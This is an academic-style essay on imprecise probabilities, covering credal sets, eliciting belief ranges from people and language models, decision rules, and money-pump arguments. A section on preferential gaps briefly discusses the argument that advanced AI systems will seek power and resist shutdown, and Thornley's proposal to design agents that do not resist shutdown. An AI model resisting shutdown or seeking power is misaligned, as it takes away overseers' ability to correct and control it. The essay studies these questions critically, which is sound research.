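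If an agent has a single probability distribution, its ticket prices determine its price for every other gamble. Miranda and Destercke (2014) point out that this fails for imprecise beliefs. Suppose an agent can't decide between three forecasters, who give three outcomes the probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Its credal set contains these distributions and all their mixtures, so the probability of each outcome ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. A second agent's credal set contains every distribution that gives each outcome between 0.2 and 0.5. The two agents have the same prices for every ticket, so an observer who offered only tickets couldn't tell them apart. But for a gamble that pays 0, 10 and 20 on the three outcomes, the first agent will pay up to 8 and the second up to 7, because only the second agent's set includes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

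A still more general approach starts from the gambles an agent accepts and derives prices from them. A gamble is desirable to an agent if the agent would rather have it than nothing. In a coherent set of desirable gambles, the agent accepts any gamble that might gain and can't lose, any positive multiple of a gamble it accepts, and the sum of any two gambles it accepts. De Cooman's *Imprecise probabilities* shows that an observer can extend a list of accepted gambles to a coherent set unless some combination of them can never gain anything. The buying price of a gamble f is then the highest α for which "f minus α" is in the set.

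This approach suits experiments on AI systems because such experiments record which offers a system accepts. But its rules for adding and multiplying offers are strong assumptions. A model that buys one ticket at 0.30 might well refuse to buy ten for 3.00 in total, and an observer who applied the rules without offering it the ten tickets would then be wrong about what it accepts.

### What a few prices imply

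Suppose a system faces three possible outcomes, a, b and c. It will pay 0.3 for a ticket on a and 0.2 for a ticket on b, and will sell a ticket on c for 0.4. The observer then knows that every distribution in the system's credal set has P(a) ≥ 0.3, P(b) ≥ 0.2 and P(c) ≤ 0.4. These inequalities, together with the rule that probabilities add up to 1 and can't be negative, define a four-sided region. The table lists the region's corners and, for each corner, the expected payoff of a gamble that pays 10 on a, 0 on b and −5 on c.

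| P(a) | P(b) | P(c) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 8 |

The expected payoff is 10P(a) − 5P(c), which is linear, so its smallest and largest values are at corners. The smallest value, 1, is the system's buying price for the gamble, and the largest, 8, is its selling price. The corners also give ticket prices that the observer never asked about. For example, the system should sell a ticket on a for 0.8 and a ticket on b for 0.7.

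Walley called this step natural extension. Troffaes notes that it's a linear program when there are finitely many outcomes and prices. A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and standard software can solve one with far more outcomes than anyone could check by hand.

The same answers can be derived from the trades without using probabilities. The system could buy ten tickets on a for 3 and sell five tickets on c for 2. Together these trades would cost 1 and pay 10 on a, 0 on b and −5 on c, which is the gamble. A system that accepts both trades should therefore pay 1 for the gamble. For the selling price, suppose the system buys ten tickets on b for 2, which leaves it with −2 on a, 8 on b and −2 on c. Selling the gamble for 8 instead would leave it with −2 on a, 8 on b and 13 on c, which is never worse, so it should accept that trade too.

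Natural extension gives only the prices the system has already committed to, and the system's actual range may be narrower. The observer can test this by offering the gamble at 2. If the system buys, the observer adds the inequality 10P(a) − 5P(c) ≥ 2, which removes the first corner in the table. If it refuses, the corner stays. A sensible observer would choose each new offer to remove as much of the remaining region as possible. If the inequalities rule out every distribution, the system has exposed itself to a sure loss.

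### Rewarding an honest range

A proper scoring rule gives an agent with a single credence a reason to report it, but it is harder to reward an agent for reporting a range truthfully. An agent can name a lower buying price and a higher selling price than it would really accept and still be coherent, and any trade that still takes place is on better terms for it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, show that if the agent suspects the other trader already knows the answer, its safe strategy is to buy at 0 and sell at 1, and an observer learns nothing about its credences from those prices.

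Take-it-or-leave-it offers reduce this problem, because the agent can't improve the price by refusing. But if refusals lead to better offers later, as they do in bisection, an agent that notices the pattern could refuse a good price to get a better one. With a language model, the observer can avoid this by making every offer in a fresh conversation.

Scoring rules aren't an easy alternative. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, prove that no continuous scoring rule that gives a single number as its score is strictly proper for ranges. For example, a natural attempt is to give an agent that reports the range p to q a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Everyone will then report 0 to 1, which never incurs a penalty. Adding the width of the range to the penalty prevents this but creates another problem. Whether or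 not the event happens, the penalty is now 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625 for the range 0.25–0.75 and only 0.25 for the single number 0.5. An agent that really has the range 0.25–0.75 should therefore report 0.5.

Changing the size of the width penalty won't help. Suppose a rule already works for agents with single credences. It assigns any range two penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. If some single number has penalties at least as low in both cases, an agent with that range has no reason to report the range instead of the number. If there is no such number, some agent with a single credence expects a lower penalty from reporting the range than from reporting its credence, so the rule no longer works for single credences. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that a philosopher can't hold both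 that accuracy is what makes credences rational and that rational credences may be imprecise.

#### Ways around the theorem

An observer can still elicit one end of the range at a time. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider a cautious agent that judges each report by its worst expected penalty over the credal set. For the lower end, the agent reports r and receives a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 + r² if it doesn't. Its expected penalty at probability P is

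1 + r² − 2rP.

This is largest when P is the lower probability, so the cautious agent minimises it by reporting the lower probability. A mirror-image rule elicits the upper probability. Adding the two penalties together recreates the earlier problem, since an agent with the range 0 to 1 would then have a penalty of 2 for reporting its range honestly and only 1.5 for reporting 0.5. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead use the second penalty only to break ties in the first. Payments in money can't reproduce this ordering, but an experimenter could ask a language model for the two ends in separate conversations, so it never faces the combined penalty.

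Schervish and colleagues keep an ordinary proper rule and ask the agent for every forecast it finds acceptable. If the agent accepts any forecast that is best under at least one distribution in its credal set, its answers are exactly its set of probabilities for the event. But the cautious agent finds only one forecast acceptable. Under the quadratic rule, that forecast is 0.5 if the agent's range contains 0.5, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to 0.5. A cautious agent whose range for heads is 0.28–0.70 would report 0.5, just like an agent that knows the coin is fair. The observer's ability to learn the agent's beliefs depends on how the agent chooses when those beliefs are imprecise, which the next section covers.

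A forecaster whose beliefs form a set of distributions can't tell which report is best because it doesn't know how to weigh those distributions. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) settles this with the rule that the forecast's user applies to turn a range into a decision, perhaps by averaging or by preparing for the worst case. But if the forecaster knew the exact rule, it could tailor its report to it. Under a rule that takes the midpoint, for instance, 0.6 and 0.5–0.7 are equally good reports. The user therefore announces only the chance of using each rule. If the user might take the lowest value, the midpoint or the highest value, a forecaster with the range 0.5–0.7 can do well in all three cases only by reporting 0.5–0.7.

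Singh and colleagues show that randomising in this way makes honest reporting strictly best. This requires the forecaster to judge its own reports by whichever rule the user draws, and without the announcement the impossibility result holds again. It's unclear whether a language model would take such an announcement into account or state the same range regardless.

### Matching an event to a half-known urn

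Economists have also measured ranges from people's choices. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2024), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, begin with the weakness of matching probabilities. Suppose a person has the range L to U for an event E and values a bet on E at a mixture of the two ends. The matching probability is then

αL + (1 − α)U,

where α is higher for people who are more averse to ambiguity. Someone with the range 0.4–0.8 and an α of 0.75 has a matching probability of 0.5 for E and 0.3 for not-E. Someone with the narrower range 0.5–0.7 and an α of 1 has exactly the same two matching probabilities. The observer has two equations and three unknowns.

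Abdellaoui and colleagues solve this by giving the comparison urn a range too. The urn contains only red and blue balls, and the person knows the minimum share of each colour but not the colour of the rest. If at least 40 of 100 balls are red and at least 20 are blue, the chance of drawing red is between 0.4 and 0.8. The experimenter looks for an urn that makes the person indifferent both between betting on E and betting on red, and between betting against E and betting on blue. The urn's range is then the person's range for E. Aversion to ambiguity lowers the value of both bets in each comparison equally, so it cancels out. If α is exactly one half, the width of the range makes no difference to any choice, so the method can't recover it.

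The method works only if the person has the same attitude towards the urn's unknown balls as towards the event. This assumption seems reasonable for a bag of coloured chips, but it would fail for someone who enjoys betting on football and dislikes betting on urns.

Abdellaoui and colleagues searched for the matching urn by bisection and then confirmed it with a list of choices. They ran three laboratory experiments with real payments. In the first, people bet on the colour of the next chip from a bag after seeing a sample of its contents. The other two used natural quantities such as the daily minimum temperature in Paris in winter. Most people had a range rather than a single number. The ranges moved in the direction of the sample, narrowed when people had more information, and usually agreed with the objective probability where there was one.

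In the first experiment, people also stated a range in words. In aggregate, the stated ranges were similar to those inferred from their choices, although they tended to be wider when people had a lot of information. This is the main evidence that asking for a range can work, but it may not carry over from people to language models.

### Ranges that a language model states

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, ask language models for a range directly. For each candidate answer to a question, they prompt the model for the smallest probability it considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible. The lower probabilities must add up to at most 1, and a program repeats the request until they do. The overall uncertainty score is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities, so lower probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and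 0.1 would give a score of 0.1. The score doesn't use the upper probabilities, and the program doesn't check them.

In the first test, an artificial task, GPT-5-mini saw examples of a rule that changes and reorders the letters of a word, then had to apply the rule to a new word. Yang and colleagues also put some output letters into lower case at random. More randomness makes the exact output harder to predict even for someone who knows the rule, whereas more examples make the rule clearer. With 80 examples, raising the share of random lower-case letters from 0 to 0.5 increased the uncertainty in the model's single stated probability but hardly changed its range score. With the randomness fixed, adding examples lowered both the model's errors and its range score, while the uncertainty in the single probability stayed high. The range score therefore responded to missing knowledge of the rule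 rather than to randomness in the output, as a measure of imprecision should.

They then gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, 200 questions from each of three standard sets. The table shows, for each uncertainty score, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the last column, the lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest of five single probabilities the model stated in separate runs.

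| Model and questions | Single probability | Stated range | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.730 | 0.698 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.713 | 0.598 |

Asking for a range made little difference with GPT-5 and improved Gemini's figures by 0.04 to 0.05. This modest gain doesn't measure the range a model would show by betting, because a score can predict errors well even if the model would trade at every price inside its stated range. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully verify their assumption that the stated values are approximately rational.

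They do compare the ranges with one kind of choice, the answer the model picks. On AmbigQA, the model's answer matched the candidate with the highest lower probability more often than it matched the candidate with the highest upper probability or the highest single probability. That suggests some link between the ranges and what the model does. But picking an answer shows only how the model ranks the candidates, so an observer can't use it to locate either end of a range.

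Another of their prompts looks much closer to Walley's method. The model must state the most it would pay for a bet on each answer that pays $1 if that answer is correct. But the prompt also requires the prices to add up to exactly $1, and the program queries the model again if they don't. A bettor with imprecise beliefs would normally give maximum buying prices that add up to less than $1, and the shortfall would be the evidence of a range. Because the prompt rules out a shortfall, the prices can't reveal imprecision. This isn't a flaw in the experiment, since Yang and colleagues intended the prompt to measure ordinary uncertainty.

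### Ranges from several versions of a model

The range over five runs in the table measures how much a model's stated probability varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, instead get a range from differences in training. They train five adapters for one language model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The adapters learn from the same data, but with different settings and random samples. For each possible answer, the lower probability is the smallest that any of the five versions gives, and the upper probability is the largest.

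The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every alternative. If answer A has a range of 0.55 to 0.80 and the closest alternative has a range of 0.10 to 0.35, the system answers A. If the alternative's range extends to 0.60, the system returns both answers.

Manchingal and colleagues tested this on three fairly small models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On multiple-choice questions, the system committed 73–91% of the time and was right in 89–98% of those cases. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text, it committed 31–48% of the time. When the researchers replaced the passage with the wrong one, that rate fell to 4–8%, so the ranges widened when the evidence no longer supported an answer.

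These ranges depend on the experimenter's choices in a way that a bettor's range doesn't. Adding a sixth adapter could widen them but not narrow them, because another number can't raise the minimum or lower the maximum. The ranges also describe five versions of a system, whereas a deployed system is usually one version, which may give a sharp probability.

Another difference is that the probabilities concern what the model will write, which need not be a claim about the world. On 250 harmful requests, the Gemma system committed 97% of the time, always to a refusal, with an average lower probability of 0.93. On harmless requests, the average lower probability was 0.32. A refusal is neither true nor false, so the 0.93 can't be a credence and means only that all five versions were very likely to refuse. For a factual question, the probability that the model writes an answer may be close to its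 credence that the answer is correct, but showing this requires separate evidence.

Neither experiment offers a language model both sides of a bet, and it may be that no published experiment does. It would be easy to offer a model tickets on an event and on its opposite at a series of prices, each in a fresh conversation, and compare the resulting range of credence with the range the model states. Bets on a fair coin would serve as a control, because a model that leaves a wide gap between its buying and selling prices for those bets has some reason for refusing other than a lack of evidence. The half-known urn would also be easy to describe in a prompt, although models have probably read about many such urns in training and may give a textbook answer.

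## How an agent with imprecise beliefs may choose, and whether it can be exploited

When an agent's beliefs form a credal set, each option has a range of expected utilities, and decision theorists have proposed several ways to compare those ranges.

Suppose an agent's credence in E runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and it must take one of three options. Option f pays 10 units of utility if E happens, g pays 10 if E doesn't happen, and h pays 4.5 for sure. At a credence of p, the expected payoff is 10p for f and 10(1 − p) for g, so each ranges from 3 to 7.

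### Five rules for one credal set

Under interval dominance, the agent rejects an option if its highest expected payoff is below the lowest expected payoff of some other option. Here the agent rejects nothing, because the expected payoffs of f and g could each be as high as 7, and h's expected payoff is above 3, the lowest for f and g.

Under maximality, the agent rejects an option if some other option has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set. Option h is better than f at a credence of 0.3 and worse at 0.7, while h is worse than g at 0.3 and better at 0.7. Neither f nor g is always better than the other, so all three options again survive. But maximality is stricter than interval dominance. Suppose a fourth option, k, pays 8 if E happens and 0.5 if it doesn't. Its expected payoff ranges from 2.75 to 5.75, which is high enough to survive interval dominance. The agent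 rejects k under maximality, however, because f has a higher expected payoff at every credence from 0.3 to 0.7.

Under E-admissibility, the agent keeps an option only if it is the best on the whole menu under at least one distribution. Option f is best at credences of 0.5 and above, and g is best at 0.5 and below. The better of the two is always worth at least 5, so h is never best and the agent rejects it.

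The cautious agent in the previous section judged each report by its worst case, a rule called maximin expected utility, or Γ-maximin. Here the lowest expected payoff is 3 for f, 3 for g and 4.5 for h, so the agent picks h.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed that an agent should leave its status quo only for an option that is better under every distribution. An agent that already holds f, g or h will therefore keep it. An agent that holds nothing will take one of the three, since each is worth more than nothing at every credence, but the rule doesn't determine which one.

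Troffaes compares all of these rules except Bewley's on six gambles about the coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. The agent keeps five gambles under interval dominance, four under maximality, three under E-admissibility and one, a sure payment, under maximin. Troffaes finds it hard to say which rule is right, but he gives an argument for E-admissibility over maximality that applies to h. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between f and g, its expected payoff is 5 whatever its credence in E. This is better than h under every distribution, so an agent that can toss a coin has no good reason to keep h. No mixture can beat an E-admissible option in this way, because that option is best under at least one distribution, and a mixture is never better than the best option under a given distribution.

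### What a choice shows under each rule

The observer must infer the agent's beliefs from its choice, and the result depends on the decision rule it assumes the agent follows. The table gives the inference from a single choice among f, g and h.

| Rule assumed | The system chooses f | The system chooses h |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with a single credence | Credence of at least 0.5 | No credence fits |
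| Maximin | Lower probability of at least 0.45, and a range whose midpoint is at least 0.5 | Lower probability of at most 0.45 and upper probability of at least 0.55 |
| Maximality or interval dominance | Upper probability of at least 0.5 | Lower probability of at most 0.45 and upper probability of at least 0.55 |
| E-admissibility | Upper probability of at least 0.5 | No credal set fits |

If a system chooses f, an observer who assumes maximin can rule out a lower probability of 0.1, but one who assumes E-admissibility can't. If it chooses h, an observer who assumes maximin or maximality can conclude that the system's range of probabilities is at least 0.1 wide, while one who assumes E-admissibility must conclude that the system made a mistake or that a payoff was misdescribed. A misdescribed payoff is a serious possibility with language models. If the payoffs are in money, for example,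 an agent with a single credence of 0.5 and square-root utility also picks h, because it values h at about 2.1 and the other options at about 1.6.

Under Bewley's rule, the inference also depends on which option the system already held. A system that gives up h for f must have a lower probability above 0.45, while one that already held f and kept it need only have an upper probability of 0.5 or more. Prompts often make one option look like the default, and an observer can test for this inertia by varying the default.

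### Menus of three or more

A choice function takes a menu and returns the options that the agent doesn't reject. It records more than a list of preferences between pairs, as h illustrates. When the agent compares h with f alone, each is best under some distribution, and the same is true of h and g, so an E-admissible agent keeps h on both two-option menus. It rejects h only when f and g are both available. Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree on menus of two. An experiment in which a model only accepts or declines a bet therefore can't show which of these rules the model follows.

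Pairwise choices also fail to distinguish some beliefs. An agent might consult two experts, one with a credence of 0.3 in E and one with 0.7, and take both credences seriously but none in between. Its credal set then contains only 0.3 and 0.7. A second agent's set contains every credence from 0.3 to 0.7. The difference in expected payoff between two gambles on E is linear in the credence in E, so one gamble is better across the whole range exactly when it is better at both ends. The two agents therefore make the same choices from every pair.

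The two agents can be told apart if the sure payment is raised from 4.5 to 5.5 and offered alongside f and g. The sure payment is the best option at a credence of 0.5, so the agent with the full range may choose it. The agent with two experts rejects it, because g is best at 0.3 and f is best at 0.7, each worth 7. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2010 that if an agent follows E-admissibility, its choices across all menus distinguish any two sets of probabilities, whatever their shape.

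The theorem assumes that the observer sees the whole choice function. In practice, a system names one option, which shows only that it didn't reject that option. An observer can ask for every acceptable option, or repeat the question and see which options the system never picks. Neither method reliably reveals the whole choice function, because a model may list options inaccurately or always break ties the same way.

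### Refusing a sure gain

If an agent with a credal set accepts only bets whose expected gain is at least zero under every distribution in the set, no package of those bets can guarantee it a loss. The package's expected gain is also at least zero under every distribution, so the package can't lose money in every state. Critics object that such an agent may turn down bets that together guarantee a gain.

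Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives the best-known version. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Let H be the claim that the next object is toothpaste, and suppose the agent's credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. It is offered two bets, one immediately after the other:

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain at credence p |
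|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 | 15 − 25p |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 | 25p − 10 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | 5 |

The agent knows about both bets in advance, cares only about money, values each unit equally, and won't change its mind about H between the offers. An agent with a single credence accepts A if that credence is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. For the agent with the range, A's expected value ranges from −5 to 12.5 and B's from −7.5 to 10. Under maximality or E-admissibility, this agent may refuse each bet as it is offered and end up with nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed it 5.

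Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent never does this. He argues that no acceptable rule for imprecise beliefs prevents it, and concludes that perfect rationality requires single credences. Replies to Elga either change the rule, have the agent plan for the whole sequence, or reject the premise.

#### Changing the rule

An agent could value every bet at the midpoint of its range, here 0.45, and would then accept both bets. Elga objects that if evidence is too thin to fix an exact credence, it can hardly fix an exact price of $45 for a $100 ticket. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he adds the philosopher Sarah Moss's point that an agent using midpoints may not even bet like one with a single credence. In the three-outcome example from the previous section, the ranges were 0.3–0.8, 0.2–0.7 and 0–0.4, and their midpoints add up to 1.2. An agent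 that bought all three tickets at those prices would pay 1.2 for a certain return of 1.

Maximin does better than Elga first thought. In the errata, he concedes that a maximin agent that looks ahead takes both bets. It foresees that if it accepts A, it will also accept B, because both together guarantee 5 while A alone might be worth −5. It also foresees that if it refuses A, it will refuse B and get nothing, so it accepts A. Elga credits Seidenfeld, and independently Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, with the correction.

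But he notes that a maximin agent will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. For example, before the toss of the coin that chooses between f and g, the agent values the arrangement at 5 and prefers it to h, which is worth 4.5. If it sees the coin land on f while it can still switch, it switches to h, because f has a worst case of 3. The same happens if the coin lands on g. The agent knows this beforehand, so it would pay up to 0.5 not to see the coin. This seems to me a worse defect than refusing two bets, since an AI system that avoids evidence about its own situation would be hard to trust with decisions.

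#### Planning over the sequence

If the agent chose among whole plans, it would never refuse both bets, because accepting both is better by 5 under every distribution. Taking only A, taking only B and taking both are each best under some distribution, so the agent could choose any of the three. This leaves the question of why the agent would keep to its plan when B is offered and A is no longer available.

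On one proposal, refusing A narrows the agent's range to 0.6–0.8, after which it must accept B. Elga's objection, which seems decisive, is that this makes the agent change its opinion without any new evidence. For example, someone unsure about rain who happens to put on a poncho would have to become confident that it will rain.

On another proposal, the agent's belief stays the same, but the agent should carry out its plan, or should avoid sequences of choices that are irrational as a whole. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and is offered B, in one case after refusing A and in another without ever having heard of A. Accepting or refusing B has the same consequences in both cases, so Elga thinks that rationality can't require her to accept it in only one of them.

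This reply assumes that only consequences still open to the agent can bear on what it should do, which a defender of planning can deny. Sally doesn't think B is worse than nothing, so in her own view she loses nothing by keeping to her plan, and if she keeps to it she never throws away 5. Elga compares a rule against breaking plans to a rule against breaking mirrors, but the mirror rule doesn't protect anyone from a foreseeable loss.

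#### Rejecting the premise

The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets. According to Elga, Levi thought that an agent need not use the same distribution in two separate decisions, and that requiring this would make our probability judgments too rigid over time. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also disputes Elga's claims for his principle about sequences.

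Levi's position is hard to accept under Elga's exact conditions, where the agent knows that both bets are coming, but much easier to accept if the agent doesn't know. If an experimenter offers A and B to a language model in separate conversations, the model has no chance to see the sure gain from taking both, so refusing both doesn't show the kind of irrationality Elga describes. The two refusals do rule out a single credence with linear utility, because that credence would have to be at least 0.6 to refuse A and at most 0.4 to refuse B.

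### Trading down to a worse option

The agent with a range of 0.3–0.7 doesn't prefer f to g or g to f, but it isn't indifferent between them either. Suppose f⁺ pays 1 more than f whether or not E happens. An indifferent agent would prefer f⁺ to g. But at a credence of 0.3, f⁺ is worth 4 and g is worth 7, so this agent still has no preference. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent prefers one or is indifferent.

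Imprecise values can also cause gaps. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler 2025) describes agents who think several utility functions are reasonable and can't rank options when those functions disagree. A gap between f and g is therefore evidence of imprecision in belief or in value. If both options pay the same prize and differ only in the state in which they pay it, belief is the more likely source, provided the prize is worth the same in both states.

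Gaps appear to expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Let f⁻ pay 1 less than f whatever happens. The agent starts with f and is offered g in exchange. It may accept, since it doesn't prefer f to g. It is then offered f⁻ for g and may accept again, since at a credence of 0.7, f⁻ is worth 6 and g only 3. The agent now has f⁻, which is certain to pay less than f.

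Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this pump non-forcing because the agent is never required to make the next trade. It might keep g, and then the exploiter has only swapped g for f. The pump is therefore an unreliable way to take someone's money, but a rational agent presumably shouldn't be vulnerable to it at all.

#### Thornley's policy

The pump matters in AI safety because of a common argument that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, and so will probably seek power and resist being shut down. According to this argument, "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a strategy that is worse for it than another it could have followed, and advanced systems won't do that.

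Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists. The theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern assume completeness as an axiom and are not about bad strategies. Dutch book arguments are about sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's credences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies but assumes that preferences are complete. Only money-pump arguments could establish completeness, and these depend on further assumptions about how the agent behaves.

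Thornley's agent avoids exploitation by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up f for g, it refuses f⁻ and keeps g. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred f⁻ to g.

The argument that the policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Under these assumptions, the agent will move on only if some later option is no worse than everything it is giving up. An agent that doesn't know which trades are coming can still lose, but Thornley attributes this to its ignorance, not its preferences.

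The policy as worded also works only if the agent's information stays the same. Suppose the agent swaps f for g and then learns that E has happened. Option g is now worthless and f⁻ pays 9, but f⁻ is worse than the f it turned down, so the policy requires it to keep g, even though a sensible agent would take the 9. To avoid this, the agent has to compare plans for what to do in each contingency, and not just the options it has declined.

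#### May past options count?

Gustafsson had already considered and rejected rules like Thornley's. He argues that once the agent has g, the lost chance to keep f is a sunk cost. Only the options still available should guide the choice between g and f⁻, so taking f⁻ isn't irrational. He therefore thinks the mistake is the first trade. In his view, an agent that can foresee the offer of f⁻ must hold on to f, even if it is certain that it would later keep g.

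Elga needs the same assumption for Sally. He and Gustafsson both treat an agent's history as irrelevant once its remaining options are fixed. This principle is attractive for an agent with complete preferences, which loses nothing by following it. But it puts an agent with gaps in its preferences at a disadvantage, as Gustafsson's own conclusion shows, because the agent must pass up g even when taking it would have been safe.

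The principle is also about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about advanced AI is a prediction. Thornley only needs it to be possible for a capable system to remember what it turned down. Nothing prevents a developer from building such a system, and a system that remembered this would avoid the loss whether or not its reasons were rational.

### Whether such agents complete their preferences

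In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) accept that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid being money-pumped, but argue that it will want to remove the gaps. In their example, John and David must share a pizza and change it only if both prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni. If they start with mushroom and are offered only those moves, they keep it, although both would rather have pepperoni.

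They can do better with a contract. John gives up his veto on moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on moves from anchovy to pepperoni. If the second kind of offer is twice as common as the first, a random draw can bind David with probability one half. On average, as many pizzas then change into anchovy as out of it, and overall some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. Both people gain, and together they now behave as if they had a single complete ranking.

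An agent with a credal set resembles this committee if it trades only for something better under every distribution, since any one distribution is then enough to block a trade. If such an agent has f, it will refuse to exchange it for g. If it could have exchanged g for f⁺ afterwards, it has missed a sure improvement. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such preferences has an incentive to precommit or modify itself until it is a utility maximiser.

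Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their own argument. The committee is short-sighted when it trades but far-sighted when it signs the contract. The value of holding a given pizza may change as time runs out or as news arrives. The members must also agree about which offers are likely, or they may find no probabilities that suit everyone. This last condition is a problem for a credal set, whose members disagree about probabilities by definition. If E affects which trades come up, the members will disagree about the offers too. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that side bets between the members might repair the contract.

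#### Answers to Wentworth and Lorell

Thornley replies that they consider only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, the short-sighted veto. An agent that looks ahead sees that it can trade f for g and then g for f⁺, and that this plan is better under every distribution than keeping f. It makes both trades and still has no preference between f and g, so its preferences remain incomplete.

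Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) makes this precise with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It builds on a choice rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now, and picks any that wasn't strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. With backward induction, the result holds under uncertainty, even if the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it.

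The proofs assume precise credences, so any gaps in the agent's preferences come from its values. The proofs extend easily to a credal set if the agent learns nothing between trades, because it can compare whole plans under each distribution. The extension is harder if the agent does learn something. An agent that follows maximality may switch to h after seeing the coin toss, whether it selected f or g. It would then end up with 4.5 after giving up an arrangement worth 5. Comparing plans from before the toss rules this out, but the general case needs its own proof.

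An agent that keeps avoiding inferior plans might gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows what options it may face. If a mule that can't compare hay with water arbitrarily starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred the hay. When unforeseen options appear, the agent's preferences can become more complete, but Petersen proves that there will always be options between which it never forms a preference.

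A commenter on Petersen's article objects that the rule merely "frontloads all the trammelling", since the agent settles everything when it picks its first plan. Whether that is a problem depends on the purpose. Thornley wanted to use preferential gaps to build agents that don't resist shutdown, and whether the gaps still affect behaviour after the first choice may matter a great deal for that.

Elga's agent, whose credences range from 0.1 to 0.8, might plan to refuse A and accept B. An observer would then see the same two choices that an agent with a single credence above 0.6 would make, and further bets in the sequence could keep fitting a single credence as the agent carried out its plan. If the observer instead offers B in a new conversation, the agent has no earlier refusal to take into account and may refuse B as well, which no credence above 0.6 would explain.

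## Reading an abstention

An agent with imprecise beliefs may turn down both sides of a bet, but so may an agent with a precise credence. The precise agent may be indifferent between betting and not betting, or expect to do better by declining. It may also require a minimum gain before it bets, or weigh losses more heavily than gains. A language model may also decline because its training rewarded declining in similar conversations. An observer who treats every refusal as a sign of imprecise belief will therefore overestimate how often beliefs are imprecise.

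### Six explanations for one refusal

Suppose a ticket pays 100 if E happens, and a system declines both to buy it for 60 and to sell it for 60. The numbers below are from a worked example, not experimental results, and they assume that every unit of money is worth the same to the system unless the text says otherwise.

#### Indifference

A system with a credence of exactly 0.6 gains nothing on average from either trade. If the observer lowers the price to 59, it buys. A system with a credal range of 0.5–0.7 may still decline at 59, and at every price down to 50. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test, because a small bonus is enough to make an indifferent agent take the trade but may not be enough for an undecided one.

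The test also works on a choice between two tickets, like the choice between f⁺ and g in the previous section. If each ticket pays 100 and the system's range for E is 0.3–0.7, the ticket on E needs a bonus of more than 40 to be better than the ticket on not-E at every credence in the range.

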